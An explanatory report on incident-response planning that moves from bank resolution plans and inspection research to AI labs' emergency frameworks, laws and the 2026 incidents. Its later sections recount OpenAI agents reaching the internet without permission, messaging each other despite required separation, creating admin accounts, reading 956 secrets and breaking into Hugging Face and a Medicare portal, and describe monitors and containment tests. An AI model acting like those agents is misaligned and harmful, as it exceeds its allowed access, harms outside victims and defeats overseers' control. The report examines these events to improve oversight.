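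Some preparation did help. The FDIC had a programme for finding chief executives at short notice and legal templates for a bridge bank, which is a temporary bank it runs until it finds a buyer. It set up two bridge banks within days and offered retention packages to thousands of employees. The templates and the programme were ready to use, and they seem to have helped more than the banks' descriptions of how they might fail.

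A resolution plan covers what happens after a bank fails, so no such plan could have stopped the run on SVB. The FDIC maintains that current, thorough plans would have helped it market the failed banks. That is plausible, because bidders pay less for a bank they have had no time to examine. The FDIC sold First Republic, which had the most mature plan, directly to a buyer without using a bridge bank. But First Republic had survived for several weeks after SVB failed, which gave the FDIC time to look for a buyer, so the sale is weak evidence that the plan helped.

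### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had been writing resolution plans for about a decade when the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS on 19 March 2023. In December 2022 the Federal Reserve Board and FDIC's *Agencies Announce Results of Resolution Plan Review* (2022) had reported two deficiencies in the bank's 2021 plan, concerning cash-flow forecasts and the governance of its US operations. The regulators had reviewed 71 banks, and they deserve credit for finding serious faults in the plan of one that was about to collapse. But customers had been withdrawing money from Credit Suisse since October, so regulators could tell it was in trouble without reading its resolution plan.

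Switzerland's own plan relied on a bail-in, in which the authorities would have turned some of the bank's bonds into shares so that investors bore the losses and the bank stayed open. They chose the sale instead, and the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that carrying out the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis. FDIC's *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), a speech, describes doubts over whether a bail-in of bonds held by American investors would have complied with US securities law. Years of planning had not settled that question, and regulators were still working on it in late 2025.

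A government will be tempted to abandon a plan that nobody has tried at full scale, particularly if it has only a weekend before markets reopen. Although nobody proved that the Swiss plan would have failed, it was meant to give ministers an option they would dare to use, and they didn't use it in March 2023.

### After the failures

The FDIC tightened its rule in 2024 and added tests of what banks could do, such as quickly filling a virtual data room, where bidders can inspect a failed bank's documents online. In April 2025, under new leadership, it waived much of the required analysis of hypothetical failures. The October 2025 speech defended this and promised more emphasis on testing capabilities and a move "away from static plans". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) reports that the agency planned data-room tests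 for 2026.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to go much further. The proposal would end compulsory capability tests, formal rulings on whether a plan is credible, and the requirement for a bank's board to approve the plan, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). Banks would file every three years, and the number covered would fall from 48 to 32. Meanwhile, the FDIC has excused every bank from filing in October 2026 and throughout 2027.

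Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, doubts the value of long narratives about hypothetical failures. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report June 2026* (2026) quotes a speech that refers to "the compliance exercise known as resolution planning". Events in 2023 partly support these criticisms, since Silicon Valley Bank's plan was of little use but the prepared templates were valuable. The proposal also calls for more of the information a buyer needs, such as a map of the bank's computer systems.

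The same events are a strong argument for keeping the tests. A list of computer systems can be out of date, and the FDIC will find out before a bank fails only if someone tries to use the list. The longer cycle also suits stable banks better than fast-growing ones. Signature reached $50 billion in assets in 2019 and had $110 billion when it failed, so a three-year-old plan might have described a bank half its size. The proposal partly deals with this by making banks report fundamental changes within 45 days, but steady growth is easy to overlook.

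The FDIC estimates that the proposal would save a total of $67.8 million. It initially estimated that SVB's failure cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, so the old requirements would be justified if they reduced such losses even very slightly, but it is disputed whether they would have done so.

In November 2026 the FDIC proposed to drop another rule adopted after the 2008 crisis. The rule requires the largest banks to be able to work out, within 24 hours of failing, which deposits are insured, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The FDIC would do the calculation with its own systems instead. This would remove duplicated work, but there may be no backup if those systems fail.

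Banks still file resolution plans under the Dodd-Frank Act. In May 2026, the regulators announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones (FDIC, *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters*, 2026). The plans should be good after more than a decade of comments, but identical results for all 64 banks don't help anyone distinguish a strong plan from a weak one.

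### Peer review and insurers

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest.

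The sociologist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's directors that the company's management was at fault, and its two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure became powerful only after the regulator had closed the plant.

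Peers know which weaknesses to look for, and staff may speak more freely when the report is confidential, but neighbours and investors can't see the result. Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to be strict, because an accident at any plant could close every plant. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that institute.

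The nuclear operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and has used INPO's grades in setting premiums. An insurer can't easily tell how well staff are trained, but INPO's experts have already assessed this. Boiler insurers have sent inspectors to their customers since the nineteenth century for much the same reason.

Cyber insurers have often relied on questionnaires. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy after an attack, because the customer had said it used multi-factor authentication but had not protected the server involved with it. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Checking answers after an attack is too late to improve the customer's readiness, though it may make other customers answer more carefully.

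The FDIC is an insurer too, and it has proposed to charge less to banks that can show they are prepared. A large bank would save 0.5 basis points (0.005%) on its premium rate for passing a voluntary data-room test, and the same again for giving the FDIC access to certain data. A bank charged on a base of $200 billion would save $10 million a year by passing the test. If that bank has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, the discount is worth its cost to the fund only if a ready data room would cut the loss by at least $2 billion (0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million), a tenth of the first estimate of the loss from SVB. That may be realistic, but banks that are already well prepared will be the first to volunteer, and the fund will gain nothing by paying them for what they already do.

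### Does inspection change what firms do?

The clearest evidence comes from workplace safety. California's regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the other group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspections can therefore do more than produce paperwork. The result may not carry over to contingency plans, though, because they need regular updating, while a guard fitted to a machine usually stays in place.

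More inspections don't always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the pollution regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Their average emissions hardly changed. Inspectors had already been visiting the worst polluters, so the extra inspections mostly went to factories whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty.

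The evidence is strongest for outside scoring, provided the firm neither chooses nor pays the scorer. Factories in Gujarat normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an earlier experiment there, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories then reduced their pollution. A company could copy this by having its audit committee choose and pay the observers of an exercise.

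Penalties also seem to make inspections more effective. Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories fell by 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no clear effect. Inspectors did not penalise factories at random, and a factory may improve anyway after an unusually bad year, so the true effect is probably smaller. When an exercise reveals faults, regulators would do best to penalise a company only for those it leaves unrepaired.

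The evidence for making inspections and drills a surprise is mixed. The unannounced drills by US offshore regulators found faults that a warned team would probably have avoided, such as responders who ignored calls from unfamiliar numbers. But when Danish researchers randomly assigned public hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits, inspectors found about as many breaches either way. Many of the standards concerned written procedures and lasting arrangements, which a hospital can't easily change in the weeks before a visit. Surprise is therefore most useful for testing whether the people on duty can respond, and adds little to a review of documents.

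Retesting has the least direct evidence, but the case for it hardly depends on a trial, because a regulator that doesn't return has to take the company's word that a repair works. The FDIC committed to completing its inspector general's 11 recommendations by 30 June 2026, more than three years after SVB failed. They include regular joint exercises for the two divisions that confused each other in 2023. The agency could use an exercise to test whether the other ten have worked, giving both divisions from Thursday night to Sunday to prepare an imaginary bank for sale.

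## What have AI labs planned for a catastrophic incident, and what must they do by law?

Like the FDIC, AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) may have only hours to deal with an emergency nobody has faced before. Labs have published a great deal about how they test a model before release, but much less about what they would do if a model were already causing serious harm.

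### What a lab's plan has to cover

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights secret and let customers use their models over the internet, so they can still change or withdraw a model after releasing it. Their own staff also use new models, often as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

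In a 2025 report, the research institute RAND Europe divided preparation for losing control of an AI system into detecting the incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. Detection and escalation resemble what any company does in a cyberattack. Containment is less familiar, and a lab needs several separate ways of doing it.

The first is rollback, which means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version. It works only if engineers have kept the old version ready to run and that version doesn't have the same fault. Customers whose software depends on the new version may lose service. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said the full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. That delay was acceptable for excessive flattery but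 would be too long if a model were helping somebody attack a power grid.

A lab can also restrict a model without replacing it, by cutting off certain customers or switching off an ability such as browsing the web. This disrupts fewer people, so a manager will probably order it sooner, but she has to know which customers or abilities are causing the harm. The government may make the decision instead. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

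Neither measure stops a model that is still in training or that staff are using internally. The lab has to find and stop every copy running on its research computers, and preserve the records that investigators will need. The people who can do this often don't run the public service, so the plan needs a second list of names.

Stolen weights are the hardest case because the lab cannot get them back or restrict the stolen copy. RAND researchers listed 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights in a 2024 report. After a theft, the lab can close the gap the thief used, but the most useful thing it can do is warn likely victims and governments about what the model can do. A lab that publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, is in the same position from the day of release.

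Finally, the lab must know which officials to call. Different agencies would handle a model that helps someone make a pathogen and one that breaks into banks' computer systems, and some details may be too sensitive for an ordinary phone line. Arranging these contacts beforehand takes little effort, but a lab that starts looking for them during an incident could easily lose half a day.

### How OpenAI's promises have changed

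The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was OpenAI's first safety framework, a lab's published policy on catastrophic risks. In it, OpenAI made an unusually clear promise to hold safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, would call for the drills, and the Preparedness team would manage them. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" and to practise responding under the pressures of the company's own business and culture. That was a good reason, since commercial pressure is one of the main causes of neglected plans.

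The framework also included a fast track for emergencies. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the advisory group to consider its report urgently, and the group's chair would coordinate an immediate response with the company's leaders. In OpenAI's only worked example of the fast track, staff forecast that a model will reach a "critical" level of hacking ability within six months, and the chief executive agrees not to continue training it until safeguards are in place. Six months may be a short time to design safeguards, but it is much longer than most emergencies allow. The fast track speeds up decisions by senior people, but it does not set out whom an engineer working at night should call or what she may switch off.

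Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the fast track but listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI said it was moving to a more durable approach of continuously assessing its safeguards and red-teaming them (attacking them to see whether they hold). This is a reasonable use of limited time if the aim is to prevent incidents, because a safeguard that staff attack every week will probably have fewer hidden faults than one they examine once a year. But red-teaming doesn't show what people do after a safeguard has failed, so a lab still needs drills.

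A lab that gives drills lower priority may still hold them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Axios in October 2026 that the company conducts "preparedness exercises" where teams work through a range of scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. The description fits a tabletop exercise, but it doesn't include how often OpenAI holds the exercises, who takes part, or whether anyone tries to switch off a model.

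Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did add some practical requirements. For models with "High" capabilities, OpenAI promised to have security staff on call at all hours and to maintain procedures for reversing changes to its systems. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year, and expected to update it before any of its models reached the more dangerous "Critical" level.

OpenAI seems to have missed that last target. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was still promising to change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI had already paused some training and tightened its security, so its practice was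 ahead of its published policy. But staff who consulted the framework about a Critical model would have found an instruction to halt further development until the company had specified suitable safeguards, with no description of those safeguards.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team that month and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. A reorganisation can leave no one responsible for a task such as running drills, particularly if the company has already made it a low priority, though the new groups may do the work just as well.

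### The plan behind OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has an unpublished AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy written to meet Californian and European rules. The plan sets out how staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is, and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate and contain the incident, while others work out whether the company must report it. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

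These are sensible steps, but the summary includes no names, time limits or exercises. It says OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so the company is free to skip the after-action review. The two frameworks also define disaster very differently. The Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI gives the response plan a broad scope, which should keep responders from having to decide which definition applies while people are in danger.

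OpenAI's governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. If that post disappeared along with the team, the framework is out of date, like a contact list that includes someone who has left. OpenAI must assess the framework at least every 12 months, so such an error could last for most of a year unless the reorganisation prompted someone to check.

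By August 2026 OpenAI had a much more precise procedure for one type of emergency. Automated monitors check its most capable models during training and testing for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting such activity. If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

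This is a good rule because it calls for a pause when there is doubt and doesn't require the chief executive's permission. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, so OpenAI has clearly spent money on it as well as putting it in writing.

In November OpenAI disclosed a system called the Control Room. It can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, and it works from the underlying infrastructure, so research teams don't each need to build their own off switch, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, the switch would account for about 1% of a response lasting just over an hour (35 ÷ 3,635 seconds). Engineers can test the switch by themselves, but OpenAI would have to page three teams without warning to find out whether they can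 reach a decision within half an hour at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes demanding containment tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape their isolated environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be separated from. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. These measures make an incident less likely. The company could also use the tests to check how the people on call respond, by occasionally letting a simulated escape succeed without telling them.

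### Anthropic's procedures and exercises

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came closer to describing an incident plan. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the company said it "will develop" internal procedures for a pause in training after a model reached a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe weakness in a deployed model. The procedures for a severe weakness would include restricting access in an emergency. Anthropic also said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready.

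These commitments cover most of what a lab's plan needs, and few companies would think to rehearse pausing training. But they are written in the future tense, so it is unclear whether the procedures existed at the time. Anthropic also gave no date for finishing them and no interval between exercises, so a company could keep such a promise by holding one meeting.

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May. According to the version history that Anthropic (2026) publishes, the rewrite introduced roadmaps with safety goals and regular reports on the risks from the company's models. An April revision clarified that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The summaries in the version history don't mention incident procedures or exercises. This is weak evidence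 that either has changed, because a short summary leaves out most of a policy, and a company may still hold exercises that it no longer advertises.

A lab's arrangements can change quickly, as the four versions in 91 days show. A response plan that refers to a threshold or a committee in the policy may need correcting each time the policy changes. Suppose such changes, together with new models and staff turnover, create two serious faults a year in a lab's plan, four times the rate in the earlier example. The plan would be broken 57% of the time if it were tested yearly, and 21% of the time if it were tested every three months. At that rate of change, OpenAI's original minimum of one drill a year would have been too low, even if OpenAI had kept to it.

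Anthropic has disclosed some of its failures to follow its own policy. In October 2024 it reported completing one set of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This may well have been right, because a careful test twice a year can reveal more than a hurried one every quarter. But the company was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed, which resembles what happens when managers design their own exercises.

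The same page describes Anthropic's 2024 plans for handling jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. When monitoring software or an outside researcher found a new one, staff would update the filters that block dangerous answers. If they couldn't do so immediately, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits, and human reviewers would handle difficult cases. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, but they are still useful because they include a fallback if the first measure takes too long. Jailbreaks are also common enough to give staff regular practice, unlike thefts of model weights.

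### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has used the term "response plan" for a plan setting out the safeguards a model will need, which the lab draws up when tests suggest that the model is approaching a dangerous capability. This happens before any harm occurs, so the document is not a plan for responding to an incident. The lab also told the Future of Life Institute that it aims to share information with governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the lab has not managed to reduce.

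The institute's reviewers found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. This matters in an emergency, as the payment processor's missing head of operations showed. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. Leaders do need to be able to act without waiting for a committee. A lab could allow quick action and still keep a check on its leaders by letting many people order a stop but requiring several to agree before anyone restarts the model.

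Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, focused on whether to develop or release a model. Meta would stop development if it judged the risk critical, and would not release the model if it judged the risk high. These decisions are especially important when a company makes its model weights public, because it has few options afterwards. Meta has since published a second version with more detail on how it identifies risks.

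In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that listed its emergency steps more explicitly than most. If the company learned of an imminent and very harmful event, it might notify law enforcement, cut off the users involved, temporarily shut down the whole system, and then investigate the causes. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework and an F overall. They found no procedure connecting its risk test results to its decisions about releasing models. A company may not be ready to carry out even a sensible list of emergency steps, so outsiders need other evidence that it is prepared.

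### What the labs reported about their readiness

The Future of Life Institute tried to collect some. For its July 2026 index, it asked labs which of five emergency measures they had in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other" and added comments, while Z.ai, a Chinese lab, claimed all five:

| Measure | Z.ai | OpenAI's comments | Anthropic's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide rollback within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Can roll back quickly, and did so in 2025 | Links to policies |
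| Worldwide restriction of capabilities, tested in the past year | Yes | Can restrict them, no test mentioned | Links to policies |
| At least one full live drill in the past year | Yes | Not mentioned | Links to policies |
| Written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Yes | Written plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Links to policies |
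| 24-hour contacts with government agencies for each type of risk | Yes | Not mentioned | Links to policies |

The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta, although both returned the survey. They may have skipped the question, or the table may be wrong, since for another question it appears to repeat Google's comments about its Gemini model in OpenAI's column.

OpenAI gave its rollback of the GPT-4o update as an example of success. A real rollback is better evidence than a drill, because customers were using the model and nobody had arranged the conditions. But this one took about twice as long as the 12 hours in the survey question, and it happened more than a year before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It shows that OpenAI can withdraw a model worldwide, but not that it can do so within 12 hours.

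Z.ai's five claims are the strongest in the survey and the hardest to believe without proof. The company has not published a safety framework, and the reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment. It reported a technical safety team of "10+" people. Filling one post around the clock (168 hours a week) takes more than four full-time employees, so a duty roster would occupy a large part of that team unless other engineers share the work or people can be on call at home. The claims may still be true. The reviewers gave Z.ai credit for some meaningful incident-response arrangements, and a small company with fewer products may find a rollback easier. The institute did not ask when the drill took place or how long the rollback took, and either detail would have made the answer much more informative.

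Anthropic's answer is the least informative because it only links to the company's policies and transparency page, which a reader would have to search for each measure. The company may have had legal or security reasons for not ticking boxes, since a public list of missing measures could help an attacker. That risk is a weaker reason for not saying whether it has held a drill.

OpenAI reported that it has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk. Z.ai said it must tell a regulator. Asked how far they had put their frameworks into practice, Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and OpenAI "implementation in progress". OpenAI may have made the least progress, or it may have answered the most honestly. All these answers are self-reported and predate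 the incidents of July 2026, so they are closer to the surveys of confident executives than to the results of an unannounced exercise.

### Planning for the political reaction

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which a catastrophic event turns the public and politicians against them. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, electricity or water. It might begin with a group of AI agents escaping from a test, or with someone finding a new way to misuse a model that is already on sale. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

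AI companies' planning for a disaster focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, according to a copy of the report in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The companies want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. One bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Anthropic declined to comment.

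A company that expects a disaster needs this kind of crisis management. Congress would also have to make decisions quickly, and some of its members know little about AI. But being ready to explain an incident to senators doesn't make a lab able to stop it. The report contains no evidence that these discussions led anyone to change a contact list or practise a shutdown. They may have, since people discussing how agents might escape would naturally ask who would notice and what they would switch off.

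The forecast of six to twelve months deserves some caution, because it comes from unnamed insiders, and people who expect a disaster may be more willing to talk to reporters. Even so, one of the usual excuses for neglecting plans is weaker for someone who expects a catastrophe within a year, because they will probably still be in the same job when it happens.

### What the law requires

The new AI laws deal mostly with publishing policies and reporting incidents. Neither the American laws in the table nor the European code requires a lab to rehearse its response:

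| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for reporting | Regular review | Outside checks | Response exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published framework, including how the lab identifies and responds to critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yearly | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Yearly | Not required | Not required |
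| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Procedures for tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yearly | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Not required |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and a board committee | None reported | None reported | Outside auditor | None reported |

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a model that its developer can no longer control. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent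 that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

The duty to follow one's own framework gives the law some force, because a company can now be fined for breaking its promises. It also gives lawyers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to four drills a year breaks the law if it holds three, so it is safer with wording it could hardly violate, such as that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". The state could avoid this by setting the minimum itself, as nuclear regulators do.

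New York's deadline is shorter, and the state can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations. The European code has the most detailed timetable. A lab must send its first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

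These reports help governments learn from an incident and perhaps warn other labs that have the same weakness, but they do little to contain the incident. If weights are stolen on a Monday, the thief could have copied them to several countries before a report arrives on Saturday. The deadlines may still improve plans indirectly. A company that must report within two days has to know by then what happened and who must write to the regulator, which will be difficult if nobody has prepared.

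There are reasons not to require exercises by law yet. Models change so quickly that a detailed requirement could soon be out of date, few officials could judge a lab's performance, and a compulsory drill might become one that everyone passes. The law could easily avoid the first problem by specifying a result, such as stopping all research models within an hour, and leaving the method to the lab. California's Office of Emergency Services already takes part in earthquake and fire exercises, so it has some relevant experience. It could ask each lab to test its shutdown once a year, at a time the office chose, and to report how long it took.

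The White House accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Its reported terms include an outside auditor, which could make more difference to incident plans than the other terms, but only if the auditor has to examine those plans.

### Who checks the labs from outside

Labs have promised outside checks for years, though mostly of their models. In 2023 OpenAI said that independent third parties "will" audit its assessments of how dangerous its models were. In 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators if it decided that a model needed deeper testing and suitable evaluators were available. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. Each document leaves more to the company's discretion than the one before, although OpenAI may have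 used outside testers just as often in practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers.

Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewer. This addresses part of the problem researchers found in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. But the reviewers examine risk reports, and a company can report a model's dangers well and still have a poor plan for stopping the model.

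Ordinary security audits come closer to covering incident response. OpenAI has its security controls audited under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. Auditors normally look at how a company handles security incidents and may ask for evidence that it has tested its procedures. This should cover the theft of model weights, but is much less likely to cover a model that ignores its instructions, because the standards predate such models and give the company considerable choice over what the audit includes.

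In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators in the building could see much that a visiting auditor would miss, such as whether the people on the duty roster answer and how long an engineer takes to find every running copy of a model. They could also choose the night of an exercise without telling anyone. Whether they do any of this depends on terms the labs are free to set, including who pays the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether they may order a test that interrupts training a week before a launch.

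## How did AI labs respond to the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several labs broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing, and staff had to detect the break-ins, stop the agents and tell the victims. The two best-documented cases involved OpenAI's agents. In June, one broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

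OpenAI's internal response plans are not public, so outsiders can see what its staff did but have to infer what the plans required.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI links the breach to its agents | 20 July (9 days later) | By 12 August (up to 54 days later) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (same day) | 10 September (at least 29 days later) |
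| First decisive containment | OpenAI blocks the test on 20 July | The agency takes the portal offline on 15 September |
| The public learns of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Delay from access to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

The Medicare delay was 83 days in eastern Australian time, from 19 June, when the agent got in, to 10 September, when the notice arrived. Counting from 18 June, the date in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), gives 84 days, but that was the date in California when the agent got in.

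### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was better at detecting warning signs than at responding to them. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent messaging others, although the agents were supposed to work separately. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

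On 5 July an internal service failed and another alert followed. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and soon had a rebuilt version running. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

The repair would have been quick and competent for an ordinary attack on a server, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company put them back to work two days later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. That team's observation had not reached the leaders who needed it.

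The decision on 27 June is easier to understand, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers and the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. A clear rule would have helped, such as stopping any test whose agents touch a machine outside it. It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the test. If the on-call staff could only advise, the plan lacked a named person who could order a shutdown at night, which the payment processor in the first section had.

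The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend in UTC. The probability of this at random is about 2% ((2/7)³ ≈ 0.02). Three alerts are too few to show that weekends caused the problem, but they are a good reason to hold exercises on Sundays.

### How long it took to stop the agents

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, and took control of part of OpenAI's research network.

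Pausing the test within half an hour of the alert would have stopped it about two hours before the agents read those secrets. But the alert was about unusual use of an internal service, and responders connected it to the test only later. Until then, they would not have known what to pause, even with a rule to pause suspicious activity.

The response became much faster after that. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The same day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack it had disclosed four days earlier, so OpenAI learned that its agents were probably the attackers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17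 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Sending the warning before the investigation was complete helped OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI also told the public about its role, when it still had much to learn, and it later updated its account. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such updates are not a failure if the company dates them and makes them openly.

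OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the model than to stop the test. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack. Staff then found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. This suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where its research models were running, though the company has not said so.

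OpenAI also locked away the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs, one of them until 28 August. The company accepted this expensive pause once it understood the danger, but its staff had more difficulty deciding on an inexpensive one in June, when they had only an ambiguous alert.

### What Hugging Face had to improvise

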